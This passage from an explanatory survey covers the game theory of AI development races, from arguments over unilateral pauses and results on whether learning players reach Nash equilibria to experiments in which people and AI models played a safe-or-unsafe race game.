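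Alexander replied that a country should not disarm or surrender alone just because a treaty would be better. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes the reply and answers with other cases, including one in which a drug cartel plans to overthrow the government of Mexico and a second militia plans to do so first, to stop the cartel and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second militia or arrest it too. Alexander and Pace partly disagree about who the players are, since Pace's militias face a government that can punish both, while Alexander's warring countries have nobody above them.

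Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a kind of pause that Alexander's definition of SURA leaves out. In such a pause, one leading company stops training more capable models, on terms it sets itself, and moves the staff to safety and product work. If others do not follow, it resumes training. Alexander had once complained of a similar confusion in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, where a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one.

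The value of the option to resume depends on how likely rivals are to follow. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post puts the chance that things go well at about 80 per cent if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and 60 per cent if somebody else does. Suppose also that a joint pause would raise this chance to 95 per cent, and that a temporary pause nobody joins would cut Anthropic's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. The table shows how likely rivals must be to follow for pausing first to be better than carrying on.

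| Anthropic's chance of winning if nobody pauses | Stop for good | Pause, then resume if nobody follows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 17% |
| 50% | 29% | 11% |

The commenter's conclusion that stopping alone is a bad bet holds if rivals will almost certainly not follow. The case against a temporary pause is much weaker, and it is weaker still if Anthropic might lose the race anyway.

A company could instead make the seemingly safer promise to pause as soon as its rivals do. If every company makes this promise, they can all keep it by either pausing together or racing together, so the promises don't determine which equilibrium would be played. Irving also disputes that companies would find such a promise easier to make than a pause. To keep it, a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence about its rivals' strategy whether they had really paused, and companies rarely act on such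 evidence.

Irving's own pause needs a similar judgement at the end, when the company must decide whether anyone has followed. Lifland proposes halting AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and resuming only if China seems determined to race, which also takes judgement. But in a prisoner's dilemma, the threat to resume gives a patient rival a reason to follow. If the company had stopped for good, the rival could race without ever being punished for it.

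## Whether players would ever reach an equilibrium

Nash's theorem doesn't show that players will reach an equilibrium, since one can exist without anybody having a way to find it. Yet economists often defend Nash equilibrium by saying that, whatever its faults, "the players will eventually get there". Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) quote this defence and set out to test it in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*.

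To test the defence, we have to say how players change their behaviour. A *learning rule* specifies how the players' present strategies determine their next ones. For example, each player might switch every month to the best response to its rival's action last month, or gradually shift probability towards the actions with the highest payoffs. A rule converges in a game if the players end up at an equilibrium whatever strategies they start with.

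### A rule that goes round in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. If both players follow the *replicator dynamic*, an action's probability grows at a rate equal to the action's payoff minus the player's average payoff. Successful strategies spread through Skyrms's population in much the same way.

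Both players start by choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this mix, paper earns 1/4 on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 1/4, so both players shift from scissors to paper. Once paper is common, scissors starts to win on average, then rock does, and then paper again.

In this example, the players go round the same loop forever and never reach the equilibrium. The product of a player's three probabilities is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/32, whereas at the equilibrium it would be 1/27. Whatever one action gains from the rival's mix, another loses. The three growth rates therefore always add up to zero, which keeps the product constant.

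Over a full loop, each action's average probability is exactly 1/3, so anyone who looked only at averages might conclude that the players were in equilibrium, though they never are. Milionis and colleagues warn that many reassuring theorems about learning concern such averages, which can converge even while day-to-day play is chaotic.

Rock-paper-scissors is a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Other learning rules do better in such games. In 1949 George Brown of RAND proposed *fictitious play*, in which each player responds to the average of its rival's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Some newer rules make the strategies themselves converge, for instance by having each player anticipate its rival's next adjustment. A race to AGI is zero-sum only if each side cares solely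 about the difference between its own outcome and its rival's, as in the extreme case where no risk short of certainty would make a state pause.

### When simple adjustment works

Unlike rock-paper-scissors, the small games that people use to describe the race (the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken) are all *potential games*. In a potential game, each combination of actions has a number, called the potential, and when one player switches alone, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If players move one at a time and only to better actions, the potential rises with every move. There are finitely many combinations of actions, so the players must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a pure equilibrium.

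For two equal developers choosing between pacing and racing, the potential can be calculated from Clifton's two quantities, greed (the gain from racing when the other paces) and fear (the gain from racing when the other races). The potential is 0 if both pace, greed if one races, and greed plus fear if both race. In the stag hunt with a greed of −1 and a fear of 3, these values are 0, −1 and 2. If only one developer is racing, whichever developer switches first raises the potential and brings them to one of the two equilibria.

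This works for any number of identical developers with two speeds. Suppose there are five, and racing instead of pacing changes a developer's payoff by −2, −1, 1, 2 or 3 when zero, one, two, three or four others race. As the number of racers goes from zero to five, the potential is 0, −2, −3, −2, 0 and 3. It is lowest when two race. If one of them drops out, the others do best to pace, and if a third joins, the others do best to race.

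The condition that players move one at a time matters because players who move simultaneously may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose that A paces and B races in the stag hunt, and each then responds to the other's last move. A switches to racing and B to pacing, the next month they swap back, and they can go on like this forever. If each developer instead reconsiders in any month with probability one half, the cycle breaks when only one of them moves. Both end up racing if the one that moves had been pacing, and both end up pacing if it had been racing. These outcomes are equally likely, so play converges, but chance determines which equilibrium it reaches.

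Gradual adjustment also leads players to an equilibrium in the simplest race games. In *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games*, Wang, Acharya and colleagues study a step-by-step variant of the replicator dynamic and show that the strategies themselves converge, not just their averages.

These results do not extend to every race. In Raman and colleagues' leaderboard race, the developers' best responses can cycle because there is no pure equilibrium to stop at. Unequal players can also cycle with only two actions each, as the humans and the AGI did in one case of Saklakov's game.

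### Developers that ignore their rivals' payoffs

A company usually knows more about its own costs and goals than about its rivals'. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied rules for adjusting strategies that fit this situation. Under these rules, which they called *uncoupled*, a player may use its own payoffs and what the others do, but not the others' payoffs. They proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with exactly one equilibrium.

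Letting players act at random does not solve the problem by itself. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell studied rules that choose a player's next action, possibly at random, using only that player's payoffs and everyone's latest actions. They showed that no such rule is sure to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

A player that is doing its best cannot tell whether the others are too. If they are, the players are at an equilibrium, and it would be a mistake to move. A rule that works in every game must therefore keep this player where it is, which can stop the players from reaching an equilibrium. In a game with three developers and three speeds, for example, we can choose the payoffs so that only one developer is dissatisfied at a time. The dissatisfied developer's moves take the group round a loop of combinations of the two lower speeds, with occasional detours when it tries the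 top speed. The group never reaches the equilibrium, in which all three choose the top speed, because two developers never try that speed at the same time.

Remembering one more period is enough to avoid this problem. Hart and Mas-Colell gave a rule that eventually reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. A player keeps their last action if everyone has just repeated their own and the player's was a best response. Otherwise, the player chooses at random. This is little better than blind search. With ten developers and two speeds, once all of them are choosing at random, the chance that they hit a particular equilibrium twice in a row is about one in a million.

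Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, show that the traps are rare when there are many players with few actions each. They consider games that have at least one pure equilibrium and in which no player is ever indifferent between two of its actions. They call a game *connected* if players who switch to best responses one at a time can get from any combination of actions that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. In a connected game, players who switch to a best response at random moments are certain to reach an equilibrium eventually. The fraction of games that are not connected shrinks exponentially as players are added.

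This explanation differs from the one for potential games, which make up a vanishing share of the games that Johnston and colleagues count. It also requires enough players relative to the number of actions. If the number of players stays fixed while each gets more and more actions, a share of the games remains unconnected. The proof covers only games with a pure equilibrium, and it doesn't limit how long reaching one might take. Twenty developers with two actions each have over a million possible combinations of actions, so a rule that is certain to reach an equilibrium could still be far too slow.

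### A game that defeats every smooth rule

Milionis and colleagues drop the restriction that players ignore each other's payoffs, which could be the only reason players fail to reach an equilibrium. Their rules for updating strategies may use everything about the game and need not make players better off. The rules must only be deterministic and memoryless, so that the current strategies alone determine the next ones, and continuous, so that a small change in the current strategies makes only a small change in the next ones.

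The proof uses a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **A plays 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **A plays 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has many ties. For instance, if B plays 2, A gets 0 whatever it does. Six of the nine cells are equilibria: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1). Each differs from the next in one player's action, and so does the last from the first. If that player mixes between the two actions, the result is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a ring with six sides.

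Each player's mixed strategy has two free numbers, so all the pairs of strategies together form a four-dimensional solid. A continuous rule that holds points on the ring cannot draw in every point of this solid, because the ring has a hole and the solid doesn't. Doing so would be like sliding every point of a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing the rubber. Milionis and colleagues make this precise with the Conley index, a tool from topology that records the holes in the sets a process settles into.

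The theorem depends on a demanding definition of convergence. Players must end up at equilibria, and they must also be unable to leave them and come back through a series of arbitrarily small errors. Without the second condition, a simple rule would lead players to an equilibrium from every starting point. They would head straight for one chosen equilibrium, say (1, 1), slowing to a halt at any other equilibrium on the way. But under this rule a tiny error at (2, 2) would send the players all the way to (1, 1), and further tiny errors could carry them round the ring back to (2, 2). The theorem therefore rules out stable convergence on the whole set of equilibria, but it does not rule out reaching one of them.

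An *approximate equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching alone. Allowing approximate equilibria thickens the ring but does not fill the hole if that amount is small enough. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, Milionis and colleagues find that the impossibility holds for amounts up to about 0.09. It also survives small changes to the payoffs, so games with this problem are not infinitely rare. Here too, the impossibility concerns rules that must settle on the entire set of approximate equilibria and nothing else. Players who reached an exact equilibrium would also be at an approximate one, so the result does not rule out players finding some approximate equilibrium.

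The theorem does not apply to random rules or rules with memory, and some random rules do lead to approximate equilibria almost surely. It also does not apply to the simplest race games. The stag hunt has only three equilibria, and they are isolated points rather than a ring. Payoff ties are still common in games where players move in turn, because changing a plan that is never carried out doesn't affect a player's payoff. In the earlier example, where a rival threatens to sabotage a leading state that races, pacing is an equilibrium for any probability of sabotage from 1/3 to 1. But these equilibria form a line segment, which has no hole, so the theorem does not apply there either.

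### Why equilibria are hard to find

If we knew which actions each of two players uses with positive probability, we could usually find their equilibrium by solving linear equations. There are nine cases to try if each player has two actions, but about 10³⁰ if each has fifty, which is far too many to try.

A cleverer method starts from a known point and follows a path from one combination of actions to the next. Each step is easy, and the path must end at an equilibrium, but it can be exponentially long. *PPAD* is the class of problems that amount to finding the end of such a path when you can see only the stretch in front of you. Computer scientists proved in the 2000s that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even with two players. A fast method for all games would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly. That would mean P = PPAD, where P is the class of problems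 that computers can solve efficiently, and most researchers doubt that this is true.

If players could always reach an equilibrium in reasonably few steps, each easy to compute, a computer could find one by simulating the players. So unless P = PPAD, every learning rule with easy steps must, in some games, either fail to reach an equilibrium or take extremely long to do so.

Biggar and colleagues ask whether an easy rule could converge in every game even if it took that long. They look mainly at *nondegenerate* games, which have no coincidental ties like those in the ring game. The equilibria of such a game are isolated points, so a rule that heads straight for a chosen equilibrium satisfies the stricter definition of convergence as well. Biggar and colleagues also construct a rule that does not favour one equilibrium. It cuts the space of strategies into slices with one equilibrium each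 and moves players towards the equilibrium in their slice. Near the borders between slices, it blends the directions.

Neither rule is a believable account of how players behave, because even one step is hard to compute. Under the straight-line rule, a single step gives the direction of an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly find any equilibrium on a given line. If the first step were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would therefore be easy too. Under the slicing rule, a step from a random point would almost always show whether the game has only one equilibrium, which is another problem that researchers believe to be intractable.

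They conjecture that if any rule whose steps are easy to compute converges in every game, then P = PPAD. They come closest to proving this for rules that have a measure of progress, a number that falls with every step until the players reach an equilibrium. If the step and the measure were both easy to compute, PPAD would equal a smaller class of problems called CLS, and most researchers believe the two are different.

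The full conjecture is harder to prove, because an easy rule that took exponentially many steps would not give a fast way to compute equilibria. Biggar and colleagues illustrate the obstacle with a contest between Alice, who says she has a convergent rule, and Bob, who may ask her for the rule's next step from any point. Alice can answer with tiny steps of a standard rule that Bob could have computed himself, so he learns nothing. She can still define the rule at the remaining points afterwards so that it converges and matches her answers. A proof would therefore have to examine how the rule works, because querying its steps is not enough.

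The conjecture still appears to be open in December 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, covers 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by 7 October. They include a theorem about PPAD but not the conjecture. AI models solved many comparable problems that autumn, so the conjecture may not stay open for long.

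Small race games are still easy to solve. We can find the equilibria of a stag hunt by hand, and a game between two developers with a few speeds each takes only a short calculation. The hardness results matter more if the players are AI agents that choose among thousands of detailed plans.

Biggar and colleagues would rather describe a game by where the replicator dynamic leads than by its Nash equilibria. A candidate for this description is the *sink equilibrium*, a group of action combinations. If players change actions one at a time, each improving their own payoff, they can get from any combination in the group to any other but can't leave the group. In the stag hunt, the two sink equilibria are joint pacing and joint racing. In other games, a sink equilibrium can be a whole cycle of combinations. Researchers had conjectured that each set in which the replicator dynamic settles corresponds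 to exactly one sink equilibrium, but Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) disproved this in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*.

### Chaos with many players and actions

The impossibility theorems show that a learning rule will fail to reach equilibrium in some games, but not how common those games are. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studies this by simulating how players learn in randomly generated two-player games with 50 actions per player.

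Each player keeps a score for every action. In each period it reduces the old scores by a fraction α and adds what each action would have earned against the rival's current strategy. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to *e*^(β × score), so β measures how strongly it favours high scores. Experiments suggest that people learn simple games roughly this way. The parameter Γ measures how opposed the players' interests are. At −1 the game is zero-sum, and at 0 the players' payoffs are unrelated.

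The strategies usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. When the players' payoffs were less opposed and their memories longer, the strategies often cycled or became chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start led to completely different play. In the most chaotic example, an action could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then suddenly become one of the most likely. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable, because play is so irregular that no amount of past data would help a player predict its rival.

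In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016), Sanders, Galla and Farmer extend the study to more than two players. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs, so they could simulate only small games. For larger games, they used methods from statistical physics to calculate the parameters for which learning is stable when each player has a very large number of actions. The region of parameters in which the players always settle at the same point shrinks as players are added, and its size goes to zero as the number of players goes to infinity.

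Outside that region, learning is often chaotic when the players' interests conflict, but when their interests are partly shared it usually still settles at one of several points. In a race where everybody fears the same catastrophe, adding players might therefore make the outcome harder to predict without making it chaotic.

Settling down under this rule is also different from reaching a Nash equilibrium. At a resting point, the odds of one action over another are *e*^((β/α) × the difference in payoff). In the prisoner's dilemma with a greed of 1 and a fear of 2, two developers with β equal to α would each end up racing 87 per cent of the time, even though racing is the dominant strategy. When players forget quickly and respond weakly to payoffs, learning is stable largely because they hardly react to anything.

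Johnston and colleagues find that most large games with a pure equilibrium lead players to one, but they study a different setting from Sanders and colleagues. Their games have many players with few actions, who switch to best responses at random times, while Sanders and colleagues give each player a very large number of actions and let the probabilities of choosing them change smoothly. Neither set of random games looks much like a race to AGI, where the payoffs follow a clear pattern in which a developer usually gains from being ahead and everyone loses from a catastrophe. If the developers are identical and have two speeds, that pattern gives a potential game however many developers there are. The chaos results of Sanders and colleagues are more relevant when developers differ and choose among many combinations of spending, secrecy and safety work.

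### Players who learn by reasoning

The rules so far are fairly crude. A sophisticated developer would form beliefs about its rivals' strategies, update them as it watched its rivals act, and choose the best plan given those beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game who do this will eventually play almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium. The main condition is that their beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives some probability to what its rivals are actually doing.

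A player can learn how a rival behaves even if it gives the true account only a small chance at first. Suppose that B has a 20 per cent chance of racing each month. A starts by giving this account a 1 per cent chance, and otherwise believes that B races half the time. Each month in which B paces multiplies the odds of the true account by 1.6, and each month in which B races multiplies them by 0.4. After about two years, A would typically think the true account more likely than not. If A had started by giving it no chance, no evidence could have changed that.

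In 1997 John Nachbar objected that the condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the fugitive must choose a bridge each night, and the pursuer learns to predict every strategy in a large library of those the fugitive might use. The fugitive's best plan is then to work out the pursuer's prediction and cross a different bridge, and that plan cannot be in the library. Adding it doesn't help, because the pursuer's predictions then change and so does the fugitive's best plan. Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, players whose beliefs cover a suitably rich range of strategies will have best responses that their rivals had ruled out.

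Theorists of idealised AI have found a way round this. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. When giving any definite answer would make that answer false, as in the pursuer's case, the oracle answers at random. Agents with access to one can reason about each other without leaving out anyone's strategy.

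In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) use this device for a new kind of *universal agent*, an idealised AI that learns to do well in almost any environment. The agent predicts how much reward will follow each action without building a model of the world. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward and occasionally tries one at random. Kim and Lee prove that if several such agents interact and each has a grain of truth, their strategies almost surely converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

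Of these results, this one comes closest to the claim that sufficiently intelligent players will reach an equilibrium. But no computer could run the agents, and the theorem does not limit how long they take to reach an equilibrium or determine which one they reach. It also requires them to try every action again and again, which is impossible in a race that happens only once.

The random trials would be dangerous if an action could cause a catastrophe. Suppose an agent gives each period's reward 99 per cent of the weight of the previous one's, and we want it to come within 0.1 of the best possible result on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim and Lee's conditions then allow random choices in at most one period in 10,000. With two actions, one of them fatal, an agent exploring at that rate would choose the fatal one by chance after 20,000 periods on average, if it had not already done so deliberately.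 The theorem would still hold, because it compares an agent's prospects with the best it could do from its current position. After a catastrophe that ended all rewards, every action would be equally good, so the agents would count as being in equilibrium.

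## What people and AI models do when they play a race game

Theorems about learning describe players who follow a given rule, so we need experiments to find out how close real players come to an equilibrium. In two experiments reported in 2026, first people and then AI models played the same race game. Both use a version of a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues proposed in *To regulate or not* (2019).

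### The safe-or-unsafe race

Two teams race to reach "AI supremacy" in some field by completing a fixed number of development steps. In every round, each team chooses safe development, which has a small cost and moves at speed 1, or unsafe development, which is free and moves at a higher speed *s*. The teams also share a small market benefit each round in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and the teams split it if they tie. A team that is always unsafe loses everything with probability *p*, and a team that is unsafe half the time loses everything with probability *p*/2.

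Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who race each other in pairs and copy successful strategies rather than calculate the best one. Each player is always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. From time to time, a player compares its average payoff with another player's and may copy that player's strategy, with a probability that rises with the other's payoff. Very occasionally, a player switches at random. The population spends most of its time with everyone using the same strategy, and the model predicts the share of time spent on each. When two strategies compete, the population tends towards the risk-dominant one.

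If the prize is much larger than everything else, only the prize and the risk matter. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so a prize that arrives *s* times as fast is worth *s* times as much. The table shows one team's payoff, in units where half the prize at safe speed equals 1.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

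When *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 at a speed of 1.5, both teams do better if both play safe. But safe play spreads only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78 at the same speed. Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone, where the population ends up playing unsafe although everyone would prefer that all play safe. Han and colleagues recommend regulating only in this zone, because unsafe play is better for both teams below it and safe play spreads without regulation above it.

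The race is a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between 0.33 and 0.67 and a stag hunt above that, so the dilemma zone contains both games. Joint unsafe play is an equilibrium at any risk short of certainty, because a team wins nothing if it is the only one to play safe. Joint safety also becomes an equilibrium when *p* reaches 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, the population settles on the worse of the two equilibria, so a change in expectations might be enough to move it to the better one without regulation.

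With *N* teams, the upper boundary becomes

1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*.

For five teams at a speed of 1.5, the upper boundary is 0.94, while the lower boundary stays at 0.33. One unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team.

In a very long race, the benefits earned each round matter more than the prize, and teams can play safe even when they would all do better taking risks. With a market benefit of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and nobody checking on the teams, conditional safety spreads once *p* exceeds 0.25, but joint safety gives the teams a higher payoff only once *p* exceeds 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. That conclusion counts only the racers' own payoffs. Han and colleagues also study setbacks that hurt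 a team's rivals, but not ones that hurt people outside the race.

The basic model also assumes that any player may meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the players on networks. A regular grid changed almost nothing, but unsafe play became much rarer on uneven networks, in which a few players have many rivals and most have few. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes most models of this kind for studying winner-takes-all races and leaving out the social context in which companies work.

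### The equilibria of the experimental version

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turns the model into an online game for two players. In each round, a player moves one step by developing safely or one and a half by developing unsafely. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who has gone further at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. Players also earn points every round: 1 each if both are safe, 2 each if both are unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one.

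A player who wins or ties risks losing all these points if they played unsafe in any round. The probability of losing them is *p*, the maximum risk, times the share of rounds in which the player was unsafe. If the only strategies are always safe and always unsafe, one player's expected total is as follows.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
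| **Always unsafe** | (1 − *p*)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − *p*) | (1 − *p*)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *p*) |

Always safe is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be at least about 0.515. Always unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which requires *p* to be at most about 0.921. Always unsafe is therefore the only equilibrium when *p* is below 0.515, both are equilibria when *p* is between 0.515 and 0.921, and always safe is the only equilibrium when *p* is above 0.921.

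The experiment used maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 per cent. At 10 per cent there is no dilemma, because two unsafe players expect 61.2 points each and two safe players expect 59. The other two games are stag hunts. At 60 per cent, a player should choose safety only if it is at least 68 per cent confident that its rival will too, but at 90 per cent it needs to be only 3 per cent confident.

All of this depends on allowing only two strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han show that always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can respond to each other. Against a player who is always safe, a rival can be unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, being unsafe once exposes the rival to only a 10 per cent risk and is worth about 99 points instead of 59.

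Joint unsafe play also becomes harder to sustain. A player who starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival finishes half a step behind, so they win no prize but also run no risk. This is worth 16.6 points, which is more than joint unsafe play is worth when *p* is above about 0.76. Fernández Domingos and Han consider four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and copying the rival after either a safe or an unsafe start. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium among these is for both players to start safe and copy. This is no longer an equilibrium if players can also use a fifth strategy, which is to play safe for four rounds and unsafe from the fifth, the first that could be the last. Against a rival who starts safe and copies, a player using this strategy expects about 64 points instead of 59.

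### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played the part of a company in a single race against another participant. They received £2 for taking part and 2p per point, so the 100-point prize was also worth £2.

After the first round, people chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They had predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict their choices.

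The experimenters added the 10 per cent group later. People in it were unsafe significantly more often, but the three groups played in different months and came from different places. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the first group, 23 per cent of the second and 43 per cent of the third. After adjustments for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

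The rival's previous choice mattered more. For a player who had been safe in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had been unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter with each step of lead, but only after a round in which both players had been safe. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the model left out each player's first choice. After a round in which the player had been unsafe and the rival safe, a larger lead went with slightly more unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they caution that the patterns may not be causal.

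People played very differently from the evolutionary model's prediction. With strong imitation, the model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at maximum risks of 10 and 60 per cent, and almost no unsafe play at 90 per cent. To fit the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation so weak that a player who compared itself with another player 50 points better off would copy that player only 62 per cent of the time. The fitted model follows the broad pattern in the data mainly because its players hardly respond to payoffs.

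But the unsafe choices at 90 per cent may have been reasonable. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival is unsafe in five of them, which is close to the average. A player who is always safe loses and earns about 7 points. A player who is unsafe six times wins and has a 40 per cent chance of keeping the points, so earns about 46 on average. Two players who both stayed safe would have earned 59 each on average, but they were strangers playing a single race and could not arrange this. Because each person played only once, the experiment also cannot test whether people would learn to reach an equilibrium with practice.

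### What AI models did

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven AI models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafely 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent, close to the 56 per cent for people. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The next table shows how unsafe play varied with the maximum risk for the five models for which the paper reports this.

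| Share of unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, though much less than the evolutionary model predicts. The two OpenAI models hardly reacted to it. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its overall unsafe rate of one third implies that it was also careful at 60 per cent risk. If so, it reached the better joint outcome in the two-strategy table at every risk level. Reaching that outcome is easier against a copy of itself than against a rival company's model with different habits.

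Most of the models played more uniformly than people did, which the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns, though about an eighth of the races fitted none. People produced all eleven patterns. Claude Opus 5 produced only two, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, with about half of its games fitting no common pattern. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while the gap between the players was the best predictor for GPT-5-nano. A model that matches people's average rate of unsafe play may therefore still be a poor substitute for them in a simulated race.

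Only the two OpenAI models played in larger groups. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither rate rose steadily with group size, although one might expect that from Han and colleagues' growing dilemma zone. But the points available each round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent), while position made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe.

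The models' instructions affected their play much more than anything in the game did. Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six descriptions of the executive they were playing, ranging from cautious to fond of risk. The boldest description produced 50 to 98 percentage points more unsafe play than the most cautious one, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played. If developers left their decisions to AI agents, as in Clifton's learning game, a sentence in an agent's instructions could matter more than the payoffs.

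It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. Giving it the arithmetic for each choice raised its unsafe play from 52 to 61 per cent. Stronger models would probably do better, but until they are tested, we cannot tell whether a model's unusual play reflects its strategy or its mistakes.

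### From the game to real developers

How people play for a £2 prize is weak evidence of how a company would act with billions at stake. Companies also have staff to analyse their position and years to correct mistakes, so they may come closer to an equilibrium than strangers who play once for twenty minutes. The participants' lack of experience in business or politics may matter less. Joshua Kertzer compared how political elites and ordinary citizens responded to the same experiments and found that only 19 of 162 differences were statistically significant, according to Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. Those experiments were about politics, though, and a difference that is not significant may still be real.

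A more serious problem is that the loser of this race always escapes the disaster. Suppose instead that a single draw decides whether a catastrophe ruins both players, as many people fear from AGI. If one player is unsafe, the other then gets 5.4(1 − *p*) from playing safe and 68(1 − *p*) from playing unsafe too, so playing safe is worse unless catastrophe is certain. Joint unsafe play is therefore always an equilibrium of the two-strategy game. Because staying half a step behind no longer protects a player, real developers facing a shared catastrophe would lack the reason that people in the 90 per cent group had to let a reckless rival win.

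The rules were also fixed, with no way to negotiate, inspect a rival or form an alliance. Role-playing games allow much more of this, but players may not portray their roles accurately. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on several years of running Intelligence Rising, in which participants play the leaders of states and AI companies. The 2024 paper reports that its mostly American and European players were less comfortable playing Chinese actors than Western ones, and that confidence did not guarantee accuracy. A group may therefore choose to race because its members imagine that the rival they are playing would.

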